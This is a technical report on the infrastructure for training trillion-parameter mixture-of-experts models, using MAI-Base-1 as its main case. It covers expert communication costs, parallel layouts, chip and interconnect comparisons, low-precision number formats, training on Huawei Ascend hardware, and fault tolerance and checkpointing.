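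### How much data each exchange moves

If T is the number of tokens on each chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of the list of numbers sent for each token, and EP the number of chips that share the experts, then each chip sends about

T · K · h · (EP − 1)/EP

numbers per dispatch. The last factor leaves out the tokens whose experts are on the same chip. The formula doesn't contain the number of experts, so adding experts does not in itself add traffic. Spreading them over more chips barely changes the amount per chip either, but it may force the data onto slower links.

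For MAI-Base-1, T is 16,384, K is 8, h is 3,072 and EP is 64. Each GPU therefore sends about 400 million numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Links inside the rack carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a dispatch takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. Over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, it would take at least 16 milliseconds.

The experts' arithmetic in the forward pass takes about 5 milliseconds at the GPU's rated speed. Dispatching tokens to the experts and combining their outputs adds less than 2 milliseconds inside the rack, and much of that can overlap with the arithmetic. Over the slower network it would add 32 milliseconds, only a small part of which could overlap. The 156 exchanges in a full update would take about 0.14 seconds inside the rack or 2.5 seconds over the slower network. The actual update took about seven seconds.

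These figures already include a saving from LatentMoE, a design that compresses each token before sending it:

output = W_up · Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(W_down · x)

The matrix W_down shortens the token's list of numbers, and W_up restores its original length after the experts' outputs are added up. The router still receives the full list. In MAI-Base-1, compression reduces the list from 6,656 numbers to 3,072, which cuts the traffic by more than half and makes each expert smaller. Without compression, the exchanges over the slower network would take 5.4 seconds per update.

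The formula can be checked against Nvidia's measurements, which used 4,096 tokens per GPU, lists of 7,168 numbers and 64 GPUs. Assuming 8 experts per token and 16-bit numbers, the formula gives 0.46 gigabytes per dispatch. On the H100 system, seven-eighths of the destinations are in other servers, so sending the data over the network should take at least 8.2 milliseconds. A standard all-to-all took 9.2 milliseconds. In a GB200 rack, it took 0.9 milliseconds, compared with the 0.5 that the links alone would need.

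In the same tests, dispatch time rose sharply when traffic had to leave a scale-up domain. On H100s, dispatching among the 8 GPUs of a single server took 1.3 milliseconds, but dispatching among 16 GPUs in two servers took 5.8. In the GB200 rack, going from 8 GPUs to 64 raised the time only from 0.7 to 0.9 milliseconds. Sarkar and colleagues likewise found that spreading experts over more GPUs made training faster within an eight-GPU server and slower beyond it. Developers therefore try to keep a complete set of each layer's experts within one scale-up domain, as Microsoft did by giving every rack its own set.

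When the experts have to span several servers, better software can recover much of the lost time. A standard all-to-all sends a token to the same server several times if the token needs several experts there. Nvidia's improved version sends it once and distributes it inside the server, which cut the 64-GPU dispatch on H100s from 9.2 to 4.6 milliseconds. Even with such software, the exchanges took 30 to 40% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Overlapping them with the computation of another micro-batch reduced the share that delayed training to less than 5%. However, the communication software occupies part of each GPU and makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

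During MAI-Base-1's training, each GPU processed its share of the batch in one portion, so it had no second micro-batch to compute while tokens were in transit. Microsoft's software instead divides the experts on each GPU into groups and sends the tokens for the next group while the current one computes.

### Separate layouts for attention and experts

Attention layers have no experts, and the best way to divide them among chips often differs from the best way to divide expert layers. Attention layers benefit from tensor parallelism and, for long sequences, from context parallelism. Experts work best when they aren't split across chips, and context parallelism doesn't help them because they process each token independently.

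Older software tied the layout of the expert layers to that of the attention layers by letting experts spread only across data-parallel copies. Suppose a pipeline stage has 64 GPUs, with attention split 4 ways by tensor parallelism and 2 ways by context parallelism. That leaves 8 data-parallel copies, so the experts could spread over at most 8 groups. Parallel folding, which Megatron Core supports, lets each type of layer divide the 64 GPUs in its own way, so the experts can spread over all 64. Both types of layer must still use the same division into pipeline stages.

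Microsoft's software does the same. MAI-Base-1 has 8,192 data-parallel copies of the feed-forward layers without experts, one per GPU, and 128 copies of the experts, one per rack.

### How the design of MAI-Base-1 changed

Microsoft reached its final design after several generations, and *MAI-Thinking-1* reports how fast each ran before and after the team tuned its software. The comparison starts with version 2 because version 1 and its predecessor ran on older H100 chips. The last column shows how much more training compute version 2 would need to reach the same loss.

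| Version | Total / active parameters | Experts per layer (used per token) | GPUs | MFU before and after tuning | Compute version 2 would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 / 23 billion | 192 (4) | 4,096 | 18% → 22% | 1.00× |
| 3 | 600 / 23 billion | 192 (4) | 4,096 | 22% → 22% | 1.40× |
| 4 | 611 / 23 billion | 512 (8) | 8,192 | 16% → 20% | 1.69× |
| 5 (MAI-Base-1) | 962 / 35 billion | 512 (8) | 8,192 | 18% → 20% | 1.69× |

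Four changes raised version 2's MFU from 18% to 22%. Letting the network hardware read GPU memory directly gave a 10% gain, new attention code gave 6%, and using ZeRO-2 to free memory and avoid some recomputation gave 3%. A faster routine for preparing tokens for the experts gave another 3%; the old routine had used only a tenth of the available memory bandwidth. These gains multiply to about 24%, roughly the relative rise in MFU.

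Version 3 introduced dropless routing. Removing the padding saved communication and arithmetic, but the GPUs now had to wait for token counts. The team overlapped much of this waiting with other work, and MFU stayed at 22%.

In version 4, the team more than doubled the number of experts, sent each token to twice as many of them, added LatentMoE and doubled the number of GPUs. Utilisation fell to 16%. Because the multiplications were smaller, the GPUs spent more time waiting for the host processors to launch the next operation. Faster attention code gave a 14% gain, and launching operations more efficiently accounted for most of the remaining recovery to 20%. The larger version 5 began at 18%, as ZeRO-3's extra weight-gathering held it back. It reached 20% when the team returned to ZeRO-2.

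MFU was therefore lower at the end than in version 2, but the models learned more from each operation. Multiplying the 1.69-fold gain in learning per operation by the MFU ratio of 20/22 gives about 1.54, so version 2 would have needed roughly 54% more GPU time than version 4 to reach the same loss. Even at version 4's MFU before any tuning, 16%, version 2 would have needed 23% more. The 1.69 also reflects changes unrelated to the hardware, so it doesn't measure the value of the extra experts alone.

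A design can also compare well on the amount of arithmetic it needs but be slow to train. MAI-Base-1 alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, while many other models have experts in almost every layer. The team compared the two arrangements in models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, keeping the ratio of total to active parameters about the same. To reach the same loss, models with experts in every layer needed 6% more arithmetic than the alternating design but took 37% longer to train. With a shared expert added, they needed about 3% less arithmetic than the alternating design but still took 22% longer.

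This is probably partly because putting experts in every layer doubles the number of all-to-all exchanges for the same number of layers. The time scores also depend on Microsoft's software and chips, and the largest of these test models was far smaller than MAI-Base-1.

Sarkar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other software and B200 servers. Their performance model predicts that, on 512 GPUs, the design with the largest share of inactive parameters takes 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the one with the smallest share. Dividing the same expert capacity into the smallest experts they considered raises the time by a factor of 2.66. They also trained four models, including one with 250 billion parameters and one with 126 billion parameters and smaller experts. The 126-billion-parameter model led for much of the training when the two were compared at equal amounts of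 arithmetic, but the larger model overtook it much earlier when they were compared at equal hardware time.

When designs were compared under a fixed budget of GPU time, rather than arithmetic, the best had between about 91.5% and 96.3% of their parameters inactive. MAI-Base-1 is just above that range, at 96.4%. The comparison used fairly basic software with little overlap between communication and computation, so better software might favour finer experts or more of them.

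### Why Nvidia's benchmark is faster

Nvidia reached 1,048 trillion operations per second on a GB200, or 42% MFU by Microsoft's measure, which is about twice the speed of the MAI-Base-1 run. The two runs used different models, and Microsoft required exact repeatability. Several features of Nvidia's test also favour a high figure.

The test forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, which removed the waiting that real routing causes. It also used only 256 GPUs, with a batch of 33.5 million tokens. That is 131,072 tokens per GPU for each update, eight times as many as in Microsoft's run, so the GPUs had more work between gradient exchanges.

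The number format also affects speed. The 1,048 trillion figure comes from a test with 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same model ran at 857 trillion operations per second, or 34% MFU. Microsoft used 8-bit numbers for some of its multiplications and 16-bit numbers for others, but both percentages are relative to the chip's 16-bit rating. The benchmark measures what the hardware can do under favourable conditions, so it doesn't establish how much of the gap Microsoft could have closed in a full training run.

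### Combining experts with pipelines

A rack of 72 GPUs with fast links can hold all the experts of a trillion-parameter model in one scale-up domain, but many clusters have domains of only eight GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, while the expert weights of MAI-Base-1 take 1.9 terabytes even without gradients or optimiser data. Pipeline parallelism solves this by giving each group of GPUs only a few layers. The full training state for the 512 experts in one layer of MAI-Base-1 takes about 390 gigabytes, which would fit in a single server.

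Dash and Wang applied this idea on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD GPUs and a network built mainly for scientific simulations. Their software, Piper, estimates the memory use and speed of different layouts and keeps each layer's experts on a small group of nearby GPUs. Piper reached 2 to 3.5 times the MFU of X-MoE, an earlier system that had trained a 545-billion-parameter model at only about 5% MFU. They also wrote an all-to-all routine that accounts for the network's structure and, on 16 or more servers, was up to nine times as fast as the vendor's.

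Piper reached an MFU of about 20% on models near or above a trillion parameters. A model with 862 billion parameters ran on 512 GPUs at 39 trillion operations per second per GPU, and one with 1.7 trillion parameters ran on 1,024 GPUs at 33 trillion. These were speed tests, not complete training runs. They show that a model of this size can fit and run on a thousand older GPUs, but at the speed of the larger test, those GPUs would need about six years to perform the compute used in the main phase of MAI-Base-1.

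Alibaba has used pipelines in production on a much larger scale. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the company has used since April 2025 to train its Qwen models. The software hides all-to-all exchanges by running the forward pass of one micro-batch alongside the backward pass of another. This works less evenly when a model contains different kinds of layers. Qwen3-Next, for example, has one full attention layer for every three that use a form of attention that needs less computation, and neighbouring attention layers can differ tenfold in computing time.

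In one test, overlapping cut the running time of some pairs of layer groups by 42% and others by only 14%. Pipeline stages that would take equally long without overlap can therefore take different times with it, and the slowest stage delays the others. Tessera measures candidate pairs on real hardware and divides the layers according to the overlapped times. In that test, the slowest pair took 14% longer under the conventional division than under Tessera's.

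Fluctuations in routing create further gaps that no fixed plan can account for. Tessera uses the router's token counts to estimate when these gaps will occur and fills them with work that can be done later, such as computing parameter gradients.

Tessera processed 20 to 33% more tokens per second than Alibaba's previous software on 4,096 to 12,288 Nvidia Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100), and reached an MFU of 39% on a trillion-parameter model. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, its MFU was up to 24% higher than Megatron Core's with publicly available settings. The 39% comes from production training at a scale comparable to Microsoft's, so low utilisation is not inevitable for models of this size. But a Hopper GPU has at most two-fifths of the rated 16-bit speed of a GB200, so the network can keep up more easily.

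## Chips, links and number formats

How well a training system suits a trillion-parameter model depends largely on each chip's arithmetic speed, memory size and memory speed, and on the number of chips in one scale-up domain. The table compares the current training systems of the four main makers and includes the older GB200 for reference. Arithmetic speeds are for 8-bit operations, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second).

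| System | Speed per chip | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip | Chips per scale-up domain | Memory per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 5 | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | under 14 TB |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Google TPU 8t | 6.3 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 | about 2,000 TB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 144 | 20.7 TB |
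| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 8,192 | about 1,150 TB |

These are manufacturers' figures, and some are firmer than others. Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin rack as available now, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware still gave its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only a 4-bit speed for the TPU, 12.6 petaflops, and the table shows half that figure. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the chip as "coming soon" in May 2026. Huawei announced the figures in its row in September 2025, for a system due in late 2026.

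### What each design makes easy or hard

In an Nvidia rack, switches connect every GPU to every other at full speed, which suits the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models. A Rubin rack, unlike a GB200 rack, also has enough memory for the whole training state of a trillion-parameter model. One rack would still need about three and a half years to do the arithmetic for the main phase of MAI-Base-1, at that run's MFU. Each GPU's network connection outside the rack has about a seventh of the bandwidth of its links inside, so training still slows down when a model's experts need more than 72 GPUs.

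Google connects far more chips, but less directly. A TPU 8t pod is a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip has links only to its neighbours and each row closes into a ring. A ring all-reduce needs only these links, so the torus works well for data parallelism and dense models. In an all-to-all exchange, however, data may have to pass through many chips. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, since a packet can go either way around each ring. If a full pod were arranged as 20 × 20 × 24, the longest route would be 32 hops.

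Google built a second chip, the TPU 8i, for running models and for reinforcement learning. It uses a different network, which connects any two of 1,024 chips in at most seven hops. Developers who train on the 8t can instead keep each set of experts on a small block of neighbouring chips. In a 4 × 4 × 4 block of 64 chips, any two are at most nine hops apart. The 8t has 12.5% more memory than its predecessor but 11.5% less memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware attributes the lower bandwidth to cost and manufacturing yield.

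Amazon's Trainium3 is slower than Nvidia's chips, but its scale-up domain is twice as large. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), 144 chips reach 362 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about the same as Nvidia's GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, but less than a third of a Rubin rack. Two levels of switches connect every chip to every other, a layout that AWS says it optimised for mixtures of experts. The 144 chips have the same amount of memory as a Rubin rack, so they have more memory per unit of arithmetic. This suits models with many inactive parameters, though developers have to divide the work among more chips.

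Huawei also makes up for slower chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to join 8,192 chips in one domain, with a total 8-bit speed of about 8,000 petaflops, a little more than that of six Rubin racks. Uneven manufacturing may complicate this. Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company sells many grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. A training cluster needs a large supply of a single grade, because chips that work in step run only as fast as the slowest one.

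### Arithmetic is outpacing memory and links

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. At 8 bits per number, the chip also has to move at least 3n² bytes, for the two inputs and the result. The arithmetic takes longer than the data movement only if

n > 1.5 × arithmetic speed / memory bandwidth

This gives a width of about 900 for an H100, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated. The same formula gives about 1,370 for Rubin and 1,450 for the TPU 8t, but only 770 for Trainium3. The fastest new chips therefore need larger matrices to be fully used, but model designers have been moving towards more and smaller experts.

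A similar rule applies to the links between chips. It comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. For each token sent to an expert, the forward pass needs 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the inner width of the expert. The chips can hide all of this communication behind the arithmetic if

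arithmetic speed / link bandwidth ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

DeepSeek's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so to hide communication completely behind computation, a chip can do at most about 6,100 operations for each byte its links can carry. A GB200 just meets this requirement, at about 5,600. Rubin's links carry 3 terabytes per second. If that figure counts both directions, as Nvidia's link figures usually do, the ratio is about 11,700, and Rubin GPUs could hide the communication completely only with wider experts or when running well below their rated speed, as most real runs do.

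The number format also affects how much faster a new chip appears to be. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. One Rubin GPU counts as 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but almost 9 at 8 bits. MFU also becomes ambiguous. Microsoft's definition divides by the 16-bit speed, so a Rubin GPU doing 8-bit arithmetic could in principle have an MFU above 400%.

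Nvidia projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s. None of the rated speeds rose fourfold from GB200 to Rubin, so Nvidia must also be assuming that the new GPUs spend less time waiting.

### Why small formats need scaling factors

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that sets its precision. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits, which give it the same range as a 32-bit number. The 8-bit format E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, so its largest value is 448 and its smallest above zero is about 0.002. E5M2, also 8 bits, reaches 57,344 but is less precise. The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

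Many gradients are much smaller than 0.002 and would round to zero. Training software therefore divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor s before rounding:

s = largest absolute value in the group / largest value in the format

q = round(x / s)

The chip multiplies the rounded numbers and then multiplies the result by the scaling factors of both inputs, which restores the correct size.

A single large value can make the other numbers in its group round to zero. If one number in a group is 60 and the others are close to 1, s is 10 in the 4-bit format, and every number below 2.5 rounds to zero. With smaller groups, each large value affects fewer numbers. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that both Trainium3 and the Ascend 950 support, has a scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16. Each factor takes 8 bits, so MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

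Finding the largest value takes an extra pass over the data. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft used delayed scaling, which sets the scaling factor from the largest values seen over the previous 1,024 steps. This is faster, but a value that suddenly exceeds the recent maximum no longer fits the format.

### What stays at higher precision

"8-bit training" refers to only some of the calculations. *MAI-Thinking-1* gives Microsoft's full recipe:

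| Part of the training | Format |
|---|---|
| Multiplications in the forward pass | 8-bit, E4M3 |
| Gradients of the activations | 8-bit, E5M2 |
| Gradients of the parameters | 16-bit, accumulated in 32-bit |
| Running total that passes from layer to layer | 32-bit |
| Routing, attention scores and vocabulary scores | 32-bit |
| Master weights, optimiser data and gradient exchange | 32-bit |

The parts that use 32 bits are those where small errors accumulate or have large effects. A slight error in a router score can send a token to a different expert. The running total sums contributions from 78 layers, and the master weights accumulate more than 200,000 tiny updates.

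Microsoft used stochastic rounding when converting gradients from a higher to a lower precision. For example, if the nearest available values are 2 and 3, then 2.3 has a 70% chance of becoming 2 and a 30% chance of becoming 3. Individual results are less accurate than with ordinary rounding, but the errors cancel out on average.

### What 8-bit arithmetic saves

Halving the number of bits cuts training time by less than half. Microsoft's recipe doubles the speed of only two of the three multiplications that involve each parameter matrix, which reduces the total time for all three by at most a third. All other work takes as long as before. In Nvidia's test with DeepSeek-V3, the overall speed gain was 22%.

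Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit formats barely shrinks the training state, because the master weights and optimiser data stay in 32 bits. Storing the working copy of the weights in 8 bits would save only one of the 16 bytes per parameter. The move saves more memory on activations, which the chips can store at half the size.

Smaller number formats also reduce communication. DeepSeek-V4 sends tokens to the experts in 8 bits and returns the outputs in 16, which cuts this traffic by a quarter compared with 16 bits both ways. DeepSeek also rounded the experts' gradients to 16 bits before exchanging them, half the size of the 32-bit gradients that Microsoft sent. The chips exchange the separate pieces all-to-all, and each chip adds up its share in 32 bits. This avoids the repeated rounding in an ordinary ring, where the chips would round the running sum after every addition.

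### Whether 4-bit training is good enough

Rubin and the TPU 8t both run 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed, but it is not yet clear how much worse a model trained in 4-bit is. The most informative test is still in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, published by Abecassis and colleagues at Nvidia in 2025. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once with 4-bit and once with 8-bit arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit version scored 62.58% and the 8-bit version 62.62%. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher near the end.

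As precautions, the team kept some layers in 16 bits, rounded gradients stochastically, and applied a transformation that spreads large values across their group before rounding. The choice of format also mattered. In a smaller test, a model trained with MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as one trained with NVFP4, although their losses after equal training differed by about one percentage point. A gap that looks negligible on a benchmark can therefore cancel a good part of the gain in speed.

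Nvidia has since adopted NVFP4 for the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family, the largest of which has about 500 billion parameters. This shows that Nvidia is confident in the format, but we can't tell from a finished 4-bit model how good it would have been with 8-bit training. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) used chips with built-in 4-bit arithmetic. In *Full-Stack FP4*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimiser, where Microsoft uses 32 bits.

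DeepSeek was more cautious with V4, introducing 4-bit expert weights only in post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes a model's behaviour. The software rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, converts them to 8 bits without further loss, and calculates in 8 bits, so the training arithmetic is no faster. The model learns to tolerate the rounding, so it can later run with 4-bit weights, which take up about half the memory of 8-bit ones. Training in 8 bits is established practice for models near a trillion parameters, but the best direct comparison for 4-bit training used a model about 80 times smaller than MAI-Base-1.

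### Training without Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so training the most capable models doesn't require Nvidia hardware. It is less clear whether Chinese chips can do the same job, and that question matters more because export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy.

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can train trillion-parameter models is TeleChat3-MoE, a family of models from the state-owned operator China Telecom. The largest has more than a trillion parameters, and the developers trained the whole family from start to finish on Huawei's Ascend chips. They had to check the chips' numerical results against other hardware, for single operations and whole training runs. They also overlapped communication between experts with other work, much as Microsoft and Alibaba did, and report that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips on clusters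 of several thousand. This doesn't show how fast each chip was, since a slow system can also scale well.

In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at an MFU of 30%. This is higher than Microsoft's 20%, although a slower chip is easier to keep busy.

Chinese clusters of the necessary size also seem to exist. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips, has switched part of it on, and runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. If those chips were about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which DeepSeek measured at roughly 60% of an H100's speed when running models, one cluster would be about 30% as fast as Microsoft's 8,192 GPUs. It could train a model like MAI-Base-1 in two or three months at the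 same MFU. The report covers only what Z.ai has built, which is weaker evidence than a finished model.

By contrast, press reports in August 2025 said that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and used Ascend chips to run models. TeleChat3-MoE suggests that these problems can be overcome, but perhaps only with more engineering time than a company racing to release a model wants to spend.

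In June 2026, the Shenzhen government reported that a group including Huawei and three research institutions in the city had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. It gave no benchmarks, running time or measure of efficiency. The report shows at most that the model fits on such a cluster and that the chips can update it. Pre-training takes far more compute. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip ran at 60% of an H100's speed with an MFU of 30%, 1,000 of them would need about 20 months to pre-train the model.

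### What DeepSeek-V4 was trained on

Press accounts of V4's pre-training contradict each other. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. The Standard reported that the official also expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips. When V4 came out in April, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* stated that DeepSeek had trained it on Ascend chips, but cited no source. Quartz (2026) wrote that Huawei had acknowledged its processors played some role, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown.

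The technical report's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training give the number of tokens, the batch size, the learning rates and the optimiser, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the training time. DeepSeek says it used both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips to test its method for overlapping expert communication with computation. The speed-ups it reports are for running models, including during reinforcement learning, not for pre-training.

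Some technical details suggest that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia GPUs. DeepSeek gives each SM (Nvidia's name for a processing unit inside its GPUs) its own memory buffer to make the backward pass of attention exactly repeatable. A backward pass occurs only in training. DeepSeek also checks its code for bit-for-bit agreement with versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek therefore wrote at least part of its training software for Nvidia GPUs, but that doesn't prove which machines ran the pre-training.

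TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (November 2026) also supports this, describing Ascend chips as having mainly been used to run DeepSeek's models so far, and training as a new step. Together, the evidence makes it more likely than not that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 mostly on Nvidia hardware. The company has not disclosed which hardware it used, and the US official's more specific claim about Blackwell chips remains unconfirmed.

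DeepSeek's V5 should be a clearer test of training on Huawei chips. The Information reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware. The software is further along than it was for R2. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and communication between experts. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

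## Failures, corrupted results and unstable runs

One faulty chip can stop a training run that uses thousands of chips, because none can start the next update until all have combined their gradients. Operators usually stop the job, replace the faulty server and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the full training state.

### How often something fails

If chips fail independently, the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to their number:

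time between failures = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

The usual reference point is still Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one per 51,000 GPU-hours, so a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour.

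*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, which is clearly better than Llama 3 and within the range of 80,000 to 100,000 hours that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives as typical for a GPU alone. At this rate, 100,000 GPUs would run for about 50 minutes between interruptions. But Salpekar and colleagues put the interval for that many GPUs at 18 minutes, so failures may rise faster than the number of GPUs. One possible reason is that a cluster of this size spans several buildings and needs more network equipment per GPU.

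The causes have shifted too. The categories in Meta's two lists don't match exactly, but the main ones are comparable:

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Corrupted results | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
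| All causes | 419 | 678 |

Meta attributes the fall in GPU faults to fixing particular defects and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. Microsoft tries to keep such hardware out from the start. Before a server could join the MAI-Base-1 cluster, it had to pass long stress tests on its own and then tests in which it exchanged data with the rest of its rack. Repaired servers had to pass the tests again. Microsoft excluded several racks from large runs because they had fewer than 16 healthy servers.

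### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, while rare ones mean that each failure destroys more work. Suppose that the chips pause for S minutes to save, do so every τ minutes, and fail every F minutes on average. They spend a share S/τ of their time saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs τ/2 minutes of work:

share of time lost ≈ S/τ + τ/(2F)

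This is smallest when

τ = √(2SF)

and the share lost is then √(2S/F). John Young published this rule in 1974, long before anyone trained models this way.

| Time between failures | Pause for each save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 2 seconds | 85 seconds | 5% |

A cluster with frequent failures must therefore keep each pause very short, which asynchronous saving makes possible. Each GPU copies its part of the training state to the host computer's memory and resumes training, while a separate process writes the copy to permanent storage.

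The copy can be quick because the state is spread over many GPUs. A checkpoint of MAI-Base-1 needs the 32-bit weights and AdamW's two running averages, which take up 12 bytes per parameter. The total is 11.5 terabytes, but each GPU holds only 1.4 gigabytes, which takes about 0.03 seconds to copy at 50 gigabytes per second.

Writing to storage takes much longer. *FFTrainer* points out that the eight GPUs in a server often share a storage network that is slower than the one they use for training. Microsoft allows only one checkpoint in progress at a time and starts the next as soon as it can, so if each write takes five minutes, the newest complete checkpoint is between five and ten minutes old when a failure occurs. Microsoft made saving more than ten times as fast by rewriting parts of the standard checkpoint software. It also kept the storage in the same data centre as the GPUs.

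### Restarting without stopping everything

The rule leaves out restart time, which can be the larger loss of time on very big clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes on about 98,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, before subtracting the work lost since the last checkpoint.

Several steps slow a restart. Getting replacement hardware from the cluster's scheduler can take five minutes. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first update after a restart can take several minutes, instead of the normal 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data.

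Hot spares, which are extra servers kept ready to replace failed ones, remove most of the first delay. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that they made recovery up to 10.9 times as fast in tests on 16,384 GPUs. With its full set of methods, ByteDance kept one job on 9,600 GPUs training productively for up to 97% of the time over three months. Microsoft also used hot spares for MAI-Base-1 and restarted failed processes inside the running job instead of relaunching the whole job.

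Meta's newer method lets training continue when a GPU fails. It divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each within one building or part of one, and each group trains a data-parallel copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others exchange gradients without it. To rejoin, the repaired group fetches the current training state directly from GPUs in the other groups while they compute the next update. It contributes a gradient of zero to that update and receives the same summed gradient as the other groups, so all copies end up with identical weights.

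This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time from 44% to 80%. However, updates use fewer tokens while a copy is missing. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the final model, but they extrapolated this from tests on only 256 GPUs.

### Where MAI-Base-1 lost its time

The 51 hours of overhead behind MAI-Base-1's 90% goodput break down as follows:

| Cause | Hours | Share of overhead |
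|---|---|---|
| Training steps slower than normal | 18 | 35% |
| No training steps running | 14 | 27% |
| Repeating steps after a return to a checkpoint | 6.5 | 13% |
| Not itemised | 12.5 | 25% |

*MAI-Thinking-1* gives the share for repeated steps as 15%, but 6.5 hours out of 51 is closer to 13%. The causes it names account for only 38.5 of the 51 hours, and the last row is the remainder.

If Microsoft's GPUs had failed as often as Meta's did with Llama 3, the run would have had about 80 interruptions. Each interruption would then have meant about 5 minutes of repeated steps and about 10 minutes without any training.

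Microsoft's 90% isn't directly comparable with the 95 to 97% that Meta reports for its job on 32,000 GPUs, because Microsoft also counts as lost time the 18 hours when its run continued at reduced speed. If it didn't, its figure would be about 93.5%.

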